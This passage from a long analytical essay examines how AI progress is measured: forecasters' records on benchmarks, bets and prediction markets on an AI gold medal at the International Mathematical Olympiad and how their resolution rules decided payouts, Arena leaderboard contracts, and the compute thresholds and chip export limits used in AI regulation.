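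The panel's cost limit can't explain all of that gap. If the first full AGI costs 1,000 times as much as a human worker, its cost must fall 200-fold to meet the limit. That would take 2.3 to 3.3 years if the cost of achieving a given result keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year. Waiting for a majority of the panel to agree might add a few more years. The panel also answered in the spring, before the Riemann proof, and would probably give earlier dates now. These factors still leave a disagreement of perhaps ten years about AI itself.

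Forecasts also differ when the milestone is a plain measurement with hardly any room for interpretation. The panel forecast when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks, and the median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for members of the public. Sarma and colleagues observe that specialists with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

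Another way to define the milestone is by what an employer would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is much closer to what most readers care about than a video game is. But no company ever has to make that choice, so an outside judge would have to guess what the company would do.

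### How forecasts of measured milestones fared

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2050, but many forecasts of benchmark results have come due. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI would reach by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The tests included MATH (a set of competition problems), MMLU, and a robustness test in which a program has to label small images correctly after an attacker has subtly altered them. The table also includes the two results given earlier from the 2025 survey. A positive error means that AI did better than forecasters expected.

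| Test and date | Forecast | Best score | Error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.9 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.4 |
| Image robustness, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.2 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |

The MATH result was far outside the range forecasters had thought likely. A year later, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's MMLU forecasts were again much too low, but Steinhardt found that Metaculus forecasters, who made their predictions for the same benchmarks after the first surprise, were well calibrated.

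The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a similar record. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, while superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which also attracted wagers, experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

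More recent panels have repeated the mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, although the problems change every quarter and later sets may be harder. The spring 2026 panel expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be about 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still holds, November's 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about seven hours, twice the forecast.

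Forecasters can look too cautious or too excited about AI depending on which group of questions someone chooses to score. In the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed, they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. They also overestimated economic measures, though to a lesser extent. The analysis excludes questions that were still open or that Metaculus had annulled.

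The direction of error depends partly on the metric. The two overestimates in the table have fairly specific causes. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tasks probably held scores down. The robustness test covers a small academic specialty that got little of the money spent on language models. Papers and supercomputers can grow slowly while the models improve quickly.

A competing explanation is that forecasters misjudged AI and the metrics measured their error accurately. Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all rose because large language models turned out to be much better than expected, so the three misses are closer to one error than to three. The difference between experts and superforecasters supports this explanation. Both groups answered the same questions under the same rules, but the experts, who knew more about AI, gave the actual scores two to three and a half times as much probability.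 Metaculus' good result in Steinhardt's second round is also consistent with this explanation, because the tests were the same as the year before and the forecasters had learned something about the models.

In another example, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in their survey when AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The averaged forecast gave only six of the 39 tasks, including this one, less than a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. AI did it within about three. People can dispute how much help Claude had with the Riemann hypothesis, but the forecast was poor under any reasonable wording of the task.

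Misjudging AI itself probably accounts for most of the forecasting error, at least on questions about what models can do. The large errors on those questions are all underestimates, while the overestimates are small, come from a faulty test, or concern something other than ability. Forecasters can also correct this kind of error quickly. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that respondents predicted a FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024, when it scored 24%. People who forecast after that result gave much higher figures, and the final median was almost exactly right.

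Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores is still little help in deciding whose AGI date to believe. Epoch AI found that in the 2025 survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, with the second group slightly but not significantly ahead. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median for AGI is about 2031, with Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. Two such forecasters can make the same correct forecast of next year's top score because they disagree about what happens in laboratories and offices once a model has reached it.

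## Bets and markets on AI progress

People who disagree about AI progress can bet on it if they agree on an event that would show who was right. By 2025 several groups had picked nearly the same event, an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). That July, two systems scored high enough for gold, which met the terms of only some of these bets.

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, who get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three. Each problem is worth seven points, and a gold medal in 2025 required 35 of the 42 points. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and scored exactly 35. IMO graders marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*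 carefully calls the company's result "gold medal-level performance", since only human contestants receive medals.

### One result, several rulings

The oldest of these bets was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at that contest within its time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

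Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so if AI won, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, because both had expected that outcome.

Yudkowsky's first forecast was for the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by AI researchers to build a system that could win gold. He then noticed that the challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and changed his forecast to whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, a change that probably mattered more than anything else in the terms.

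Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* mirrored the bet and resolved yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to predict what the two men would accept as well as what the models could do. In early 2025 traders argued over whether a new model would count if it solved the 2024 problems without ever having seen them. One side cited the phrase "built before the IMO", and the other cited Yudkowsky's end-of-year deadline. Christiano said in the thread that he would now judge only by the 2025 Olympiad. He had also told traders that he would concede whether the proofs were in ordinary language or in code. The price rose to 93% after OpenAI announced its score, and the market resolved yes once Christiano confirmed.

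This worked because traders could ask the judge what he meant, but Manifold closed its sweepstakes version, which had prizes that winners could exchange for cash. When a trader asked why, the reply in Manifold's thread was that the criteria weren't good enough for that kind of market.

Polymarket's contract drew about $1 million in volume from 929 traders, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. The contract was to resolve yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025. But its rules named two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and required one of them to demonstrate that an AI had won "the challenge/prize". In the last trades that Struct lists, a no share cost 99.9 cents and a yes share 0.1 cents, which means traders were practically certain that the contract would resolve no.

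The IMO Grand Challenge's proposed rules require an AI to produce proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify within ten minutes each. The AI may not query the internet, and its developers must release it publicly before the contest. DeepMind and OpenAI kept their models private and had them write proofs in English. In *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), a discussion among Lean users on the day of DeepMind's announcement, one participant suggested that the committee could relax both requirements. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard refused, saying that the challenge was meant to promote the methods they required.

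The challenge's rules were only a preliminary proposal, and Buzzard had called it "basically an inactive idea from many years ago" in a November 2024 thread titled *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute, 2024). The AIMO Prize was active, but XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds it, offers the $5 million grand prize to the first AI to reach gold level in an AIMO-approved competition, and Rute adds that only open-source systems qualify. A trader who bought yes therefore needed either a dormant project or a prize closed to private models to certify the result.

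Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had the same weakness because it relied on verification from the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets. A third variant, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), instead required evidence that people outside the developer had been able to run the model. It resolved no on 29 July.

| Wager | What a yes required | Outcome or price |
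|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, and Manifold's mirror | Either man accepts that an AI built beforehand reached gold | Yes |
| Christiano's side forecast | An AI solves the hardest problem | Did not happen by 2025 |
| Manifold, public models | Outsiders could run the winning model | No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won | No at 99.9 cents |

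Christiano would have gained the credit if the two men had bet on the side forecast in the second row instead. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rules defined as problem 6 in most years. Both models failed problem 6 in 2025.

### What the gold medal measured

Christiano worried in 2022 that a medal was a noisy measure for machines, because some Olympiad problems yield to mechanical methods that are too laborious for a student but easy for a computer. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed to the 2015 Olympiad, where a specialised program might have scored 35 without being anywhere near able to solve the sixth problem. The AI had four Olympiads to choose from, so it needed only one set of problems that happened to suit it.

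Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* made a similar point, calling medals "a fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends on how the human contestants do. If the problems are hard for people but easy for AI, the threshold falls just when AI is likely to score well.

After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals revealed little about progress. It used difficulty ratings by the US team's coach:

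| Problem | Difficulty rating | Solved by the two models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | 50 | No |

The set was unusually lopsided, since only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50. The result therefore placed the models' ability somewhere between 25 and 50. Google had already reported in May that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest. A year earlier, its AlphaProof had solved an Olympiad problem rated 40.

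That earlier system makes the medal look arbitrary. Google's entry solved four problems in 2024 and scored 28, one point below that year's gold threshold of 29. It got a silver for solving a harder problem than any that the 2025 models solved. (It would have failed Christiano's time limits in any case, since it ran for up to three days and people translated the problems into Lean.)

Epoch AI did consider the models' reliability an achievement. They had a single submission and produced five complete proofs with no logical gaps, in a form that software can't check automatically. Mowshowitz puts much more weight on how they did it. OpenAI said its system was a general-purpose language model working without tools, so the same methods might carry over to other kinds of reasoning. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned against comparing such results without knowing the conditions.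 A team that gets extra time, works on a problem in parallel and submits only its best attempt could go from missing bronze to winning gold.

These are arguments about how the models got their scores, and none of the contracts distinguished a general model from a specialised one. Christiano had planned for a partial success, and his forecast was much more informative than the "yes" on Manifold. In 2022 he wrote that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, but that he would update less if the AI hadn't solved the hardest problems.

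### A perfect score and a falling price

In July 2026, perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) removed the remaining doubt about whether AI could solve problem 6. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports a perfect 42 for a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports full marks for a Huawei system too. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and Xiaohongshu said that IMO organisers graded the answers and that the rules forbade human intervention. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. An investor who gave the problems to four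 other models reported 42 points for each.

Polymarket opened a new contract for 2026 with the same sources and nearly the same wording. In June, before the Olympiad, Struct showed yes shares trading at 82 cents. By August, after the perfect scores, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* listed the chance of yes as 15% in one place and 22% in another. Yes shares had lost about three-quarters of their value even though AI had done what the contract's title describes, and had done it better than the year before.

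The most likely explanation is that traders started reading the rules instead of relying on the title. They could have done so earlier, since the 2025 contract had ended with yes at 0.1 cents. They had another warning in June, when a contract on anyone winning AIMO's $5 million prize before August was priced near zero, as Orrery's *The market moved* shows. That price doesn't strictly contradict a price of 82 cents for a contract that runs until December and has a second source, but the second source is dormant and can't account for much of the difference.

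Neither price deserves much trust as a forecast. The 2026 contract had a volume of only about $6,000 in June and $10,000 in August, and most of the June trades at 82 cents were for less than $20. A careful trader could have corrected the price but would have made little money doing so.

### Which company has the best model?

Traders put far more money into monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model. In Struct's June 2026 snapshot, the contract on Anthropic leading at the end of that month had a volume of $1.85 million and a price of 89 cents.

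Polymarket settles these contracts on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings R on the Elo scale, where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

With a lead of 10 points, voters prefer the leader 51.4% of the time, and with a lead of one point, 50.1%. Either lead is enough to win the whole contract. If the top models are tied, Polymarket pays holders of shares in the company whose name comes first in the alphabet. If Anthropic and Google each have a 48% chance of leading alone and there is a 4% chance of a tie, a share in Anthropic is worth 52 cents and a share in Google 48.

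Voters tend to like long answers with headings, lists and bold type. Arena therefore also publishes ratings with "style control", which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). In simplified form, they fit

log odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ·z,

where θ is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is how much voters care about it. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. When Arena first applied the method, smaller models with a chatty style, such as GPT-4o mini, dropped in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

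Polymarket has offered separate contracts with style control on and off, and a small style effect can make them pay out on different companies. Suppose voters prefer model X to model Y 54% of the time, and X's answers are twice as long, so the normalized length difference is z = (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3. The raw log odds are 0.16, which puts X ahead by 28 points. If the length coefficient γ is 0.6, length accounts for 0.2 of the log odds. That leaves −0.04, which puts Y ahead by seven points, so a trader who judged both models correctly could still lose by buying the wrong contract.

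It isn't obvious whether the ranking with style control or the one without it is closer to "best". A longer answer may be padded, but it may also explain more, and style control removes some of the credit for that too. In both rankings, accuracy counts only as far as voters notice it.

Developers can also optimize for the leaderboard directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let a few companies privately test many versions of a model before release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions have ratings with a random error of five points, luck alone will put the top-rated one about ten points too high on average. The paper also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena battle data, and that training on such data greatly improved results on a test with similar prompts.

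Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and that new votes keep coming in after the release, so the effect of early luck fades. It also objected that the paper's simulations treated real differences between models as chance. The reply is fairly convincing about luck but weaker about selection, because a company that picks the version Arena's voters like best keeps that advantage however many new votes arrive. That advantage raises the company's leaderboard score but may be worth little to a customer who wants working software.

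In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Arena for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which was not the version people could download. The downloadable version ranked far lower when Arena added it. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and tightened its own policy. If the experimental version had come first, a contract that settles on a given day's ranking could have paid out on that version's rating.

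### Pictures and exam papers

Private bets avoid some of these problems because two people can choose a test that nobody else is trying to beat. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would soon handle complicated scenes. They agreed on five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The best model of June 2025 would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if it produced at least one picture that was right in every detail for at least three of the prompts.

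Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), using pictures from Google's Imagen. The model wasn't allowed to draw people, so he accepted robots instead. Readers disputed this substitution and several details, and Alexander withdrew the claim. He claimed the win again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), after OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms, and this time Vitor agreed.

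The two men disagreed about whether a model could keep track of which object belongs where, and the prompts tested that. But requiring a picture to be "correct in every detail" still left them to argue over whether a blob in a raven's beak was a key. The criterion was also a poor measure of reliability. A model that gets 15% of its pictures right has a 1 − 0.85^10 = 80% chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a prompt, and a 94% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts. With only one attempt per prompt, that 94% would fall to 3%.

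The economist Bryan Caplan chose a test with the opposite bias. In early 2023 he gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it got a D, with 31 points out of 100. Caplan then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Within about three months, he reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) that GPT-4 had earned an A, with 73 points. He tried a newer exam in case the model had seen the first one in training, and GPT-4 got another A. Caplan wrote that he would probably lose the bet, which still had almost six years to run.

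A model must be consistent to get five As out of six. One with an 80% chance of an A on each exam would meet that requirement only 66% of the time. The model that gets 15% of attempts right would have a chance of about 0.04%, compared with 94% under Alexander's rules. Caplan's exams also had the advantage that he had been marking them for years, by a standard he had no reason to lower for a machine.

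However, 73 points earned an A only because Caplan's students found the exam hard, so the grade compares the AI with a class of undergraduates. Exam questions are also short and well posed, whereas economists spend much of their working week deciding which questions to ask and finding data to answer them. Caplan had been sceptical of the hype about AI in general, and he could turn out to be wrong about exams much sooner than about the economy.

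### Who decides

Caplan graded the exams in his own bet, and Christiano ruled that he had lost his. Letting a bettor judge was less risky than it sounds because both men had public reputations to protect and knew what the bet was meant to test. Alexander's first claim shows the danger of this arrangement, but also a remedy, because his opponent and many readers were able to object. Strangers with $1 million at stake would probably not accept such a judge.

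Kalshi's staff settle its contracts using the sources named in each contract's rules. Staff can build consistent precedents, and traders know whom to complain to. But a regulated exchange has good reason to follow the written rules even when they don't capture what the contract was meant to measure, because any departure takes money from somebody who relied on those rules.

Polymarket settles disputed outcomes by vote. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the proposal stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, typically two hours. If there are repeated challenges, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the question, and their votes count in proportion to the tokens they commit. Voters in the majority earn a reward, and the others lose some of their tokens. Each voter therefore has a reason to vote for the outcome they expect to win, even if they think another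 is true. Voters can also own shares in the contract they are voting on. In March 2025, a contract on a minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine, with about $7 million traded, resolved yes although the two countries had not signed one.

Doubts about whether platforms like Polymarket can settle their contracts cleanly have grown with the sums involved. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) describes more than $170 million in bets on a US-Iran ceasefire, which raised those doubts again.

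An AI referee would be cheap and would hold no shares in the market, but the automated judges that Bosse and colleagues tested annulled too few questions. The Olympiad contract would be a hard case for them, because a web search turns up many headlines about AI winning gold and very little about a dormant committee's rules. Using a company's model to rule on whether that company has the best model would also create a conflict of interest.

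Whoever the judge is, a trader can put a number on the ruling. If a yes is impossible without the event, then

price of yes = P(event) × P(favourable ruling, if the event happens),

where the second factor is the s of the earlier formula. In early 2025 traders on Manifold's lenient market were paying about 82% for an AI gold, and in a snapshot from around April a yes share on Kalshi cost 30 cents. If Christiano was sure to accept a gold and both groups had the same view of AI, the Kalshi price implied a 0.30/0.82 = 37% chance that the named sources would confirm it. (The snapshots are some weeks apart and Manifold uses play money, so this is rough.)

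Suppose that in June a trader in the 2026 contract gave AI a 97% chance of another gold-level score. A price of 82 cents then implied an 85% chance of a favourable ruling if AI achieved that score. By August AI had achieved it, so the price of 15 to 22 cents reflected only the chance of a favourable ruling. If that chance had also been 22% in June, a yes share was worth 0.97 × 0.22 = 21 cents, and a buyer at 82 cents overpaid by 61 cents.

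A trader who had read the rules in June could have profited without knowing anything about mathematics or AI. A "no" share cost 18 cents. If the chance of a favourable ruling was 22%, that share was worth at least 78 cents, even if an AI was certain to win gold.

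## Compute thresholds and chip export limits

Regulators have the same problem as bettors, because nobody can directly measure how dangerous an AI model is. Some laws therefore use a proxy, usually training compute, and impose legal duties on developers whose models exceed a set threshold. The threshold works like a resolution metric, with a regulator as the judge. It can miss dangerous models (a low s in the earlier formula) or catch harmless ones (a high f).

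### The thresholds and what counts towards them

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or is expected to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. These duties have applied since August 2025.

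California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and was due to take effect in January 2027. The figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to tell the government about models above the threshold and share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in May 2025 his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from Biden's last days in office that used the same number.

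A model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train counts as a systemic risk under EU rules but not as a frontier model under California's. A question on whether "regulators will class the model as high-risk" could resolve either way, depending on which rules it uses.

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July 2025 that allow two ways of estimating the total. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of the peak they achieve. The other starts from the model's architecture. For ordinary language models, a common approximation is

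training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the model's stored numbers. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU's threshold.

Whether that model stays below the threshold depends on which stages of training count. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then adjust it with further examples (fine-tuning) and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A recital in the AI Act counts all of these stages, plus the compute used to generate artificial training data. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew (apart from one small robotics model). Adding 1% brings the example to only 9.1 × 10^24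 FLOP, but adding 14% brings it to 1.03 × 10^25, above the threshold. Their argument was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

A separate test applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company normally becomes a provider in its own right if its modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it can't know or estimate that figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP adapting a model that took 6 × 10^25 to train. That is about 8% of the original compute, far below the limit, but if the company can't know or estimate the original figure, it has exceeded the fallback limit by half. Companies are likely to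 face this uncertainty often, since developers often keep their training compute secret.

### More ability from less training compute

Better training methods weaken a fixed threshold even if nobody tries to evade it. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor g each year, the threshold that would catch the same ability after n years is

10^25 / gⁿ.

With g = 3, a plausible rate for recent years, the threshold would have to fall tenfold about every two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Heim and Koessler describe it as gradual progress, not circumvention. A model that needed only 3 × 10^24 FLOP is equally dangerous either way, though the distinction matters for deciding whom to punish.

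Developers and users can also spend more computing power when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra use.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 2.8) FLOP, or nearly 10^27. By the same rule, it would need 27 times the usual inference compute to match a 10^25 FLOP model and about 720 times to match a 10^26 FLOP model.

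Ord warns against relying too much on this formula. Extra reasoning helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods plateau however much compute they use. But a user with one valuable task can afford a multiplier that would be far too expensive for everyday questions. A regulator could add the compute used to run a model to the total, but the threshold would then apply to how the model is used as well as to the model itself. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, and admits that this complicates the rule.

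Distillation is another way to stay below a threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its answers to train a smaller "student". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but takes less than 10^25 FLOP to train. This may not work in the EU, which can also classify models using other indicators and benchmarks. Counting the compute that generated the teacher's answers would also make this harder, although the student's developer may not know how much was used.

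The most direct problem for a compute threshold is a newer, better model trained with less compute than the one it replaced. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* nevertheless equals an average year of progress at the frontier. A threshold between the two models' training compute would have covered only the weaker model.

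### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the current thresholds shortsighted. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 instead of another number. Models far below either threshold produce known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so they can't say where a threshold should go.

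Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. This is less damaging to compute thresholds than the parameter counts suggest, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only about five times the training compute. A fivefold gap still matters, since the European and Californian thresholds differ only tenfold.

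Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. In their account, compute correlates with a model's loss (its error in predicting text), loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and there were no other connection, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8³ = 0.51. They defend using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and basing developers' obligations on capability tests and risk assessments.

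Training compute works as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas capability tests need a model to test. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. For a given training method, a developer can't reduce it without also making the model weaker. A compute threshold also spares small companies, since Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If price-performance keeps growing at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured, a $7 million training run will cost $2.1 million after three years.

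The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, and their dispute is about how many dangerous models the filter misses. For a filter, as for any early warning, a high s matters more than a low f, and better algorithms, long reasoning and distillation all lower s. Heim and Koessler's case is therefore sound if regulators keep revising the threshold, but it gets weaker every year they don't. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also defends thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to select models for attention.

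Regulators would first have to agree on whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But there is a case for raising it if tests show that the models above it are fairly harmless, or if cheaper chips bring hundreds of small companies into its scope.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and compute alone with an index of several measures. A percentile adjusts automatically, but it keeps the regulated share constant even if every model becomes more dangerous. The number of regulated models also depends on how many are released in total. A rule that covers the top 5% of models would cover 50 out of 1,000. If hobbyists released another 1,000 tiny models, it would cover 100, even though the top models hadn't changed.

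### How many models will cross each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models would exceed the thresholds. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and that developers would divide that share among large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023.

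| Line | Models in April 2025 | Forecast, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | – | 14–16 new models a year (6–35) |

The same beliefs about AI can imply that the number of models above a compute threshold grows about fivefold, 40-fold or hardly at all each year, depending on the threshold. A forecaster asked whether "the number of regulated frontier models will increase tenfold" first needs to know which threshold the question uses.

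The number of models counted here may differ from the number that carry legal duties. A developer that releases a model only in China has no duties under the EU's act, and image generators may not count as general-purpose. Companies that modify models, however, may acquire duties that the forecast leaves out. Kumar and Manning's data also cover only notable models, so their medians are probably too low, especially for models well below the frontier. Their relative threshold keeps regulators' workload steady, but it has the same weakness as Hooker's percentile. Once someone trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP drops out of scope even though it is no safer than before.

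### Chips designed to fit the rules

The United States also limits which chips companies may sell to China, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed products to fit the limits. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers (later called TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia lowered the link speed to 400 and sold the result as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100 to make the H800, which had more than three times the A100's TPP.

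Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but good engineers can work around much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published it in December 2024, when it was competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek therefore produced a near-frontier model with chips that fitted the export limit and about a third of the training compute needed to reach the EU's threshold.

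In October 2023 the US government dropped the condition on link speed and added one on performance density:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres.

This was meant to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips that each stayed under the limit. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

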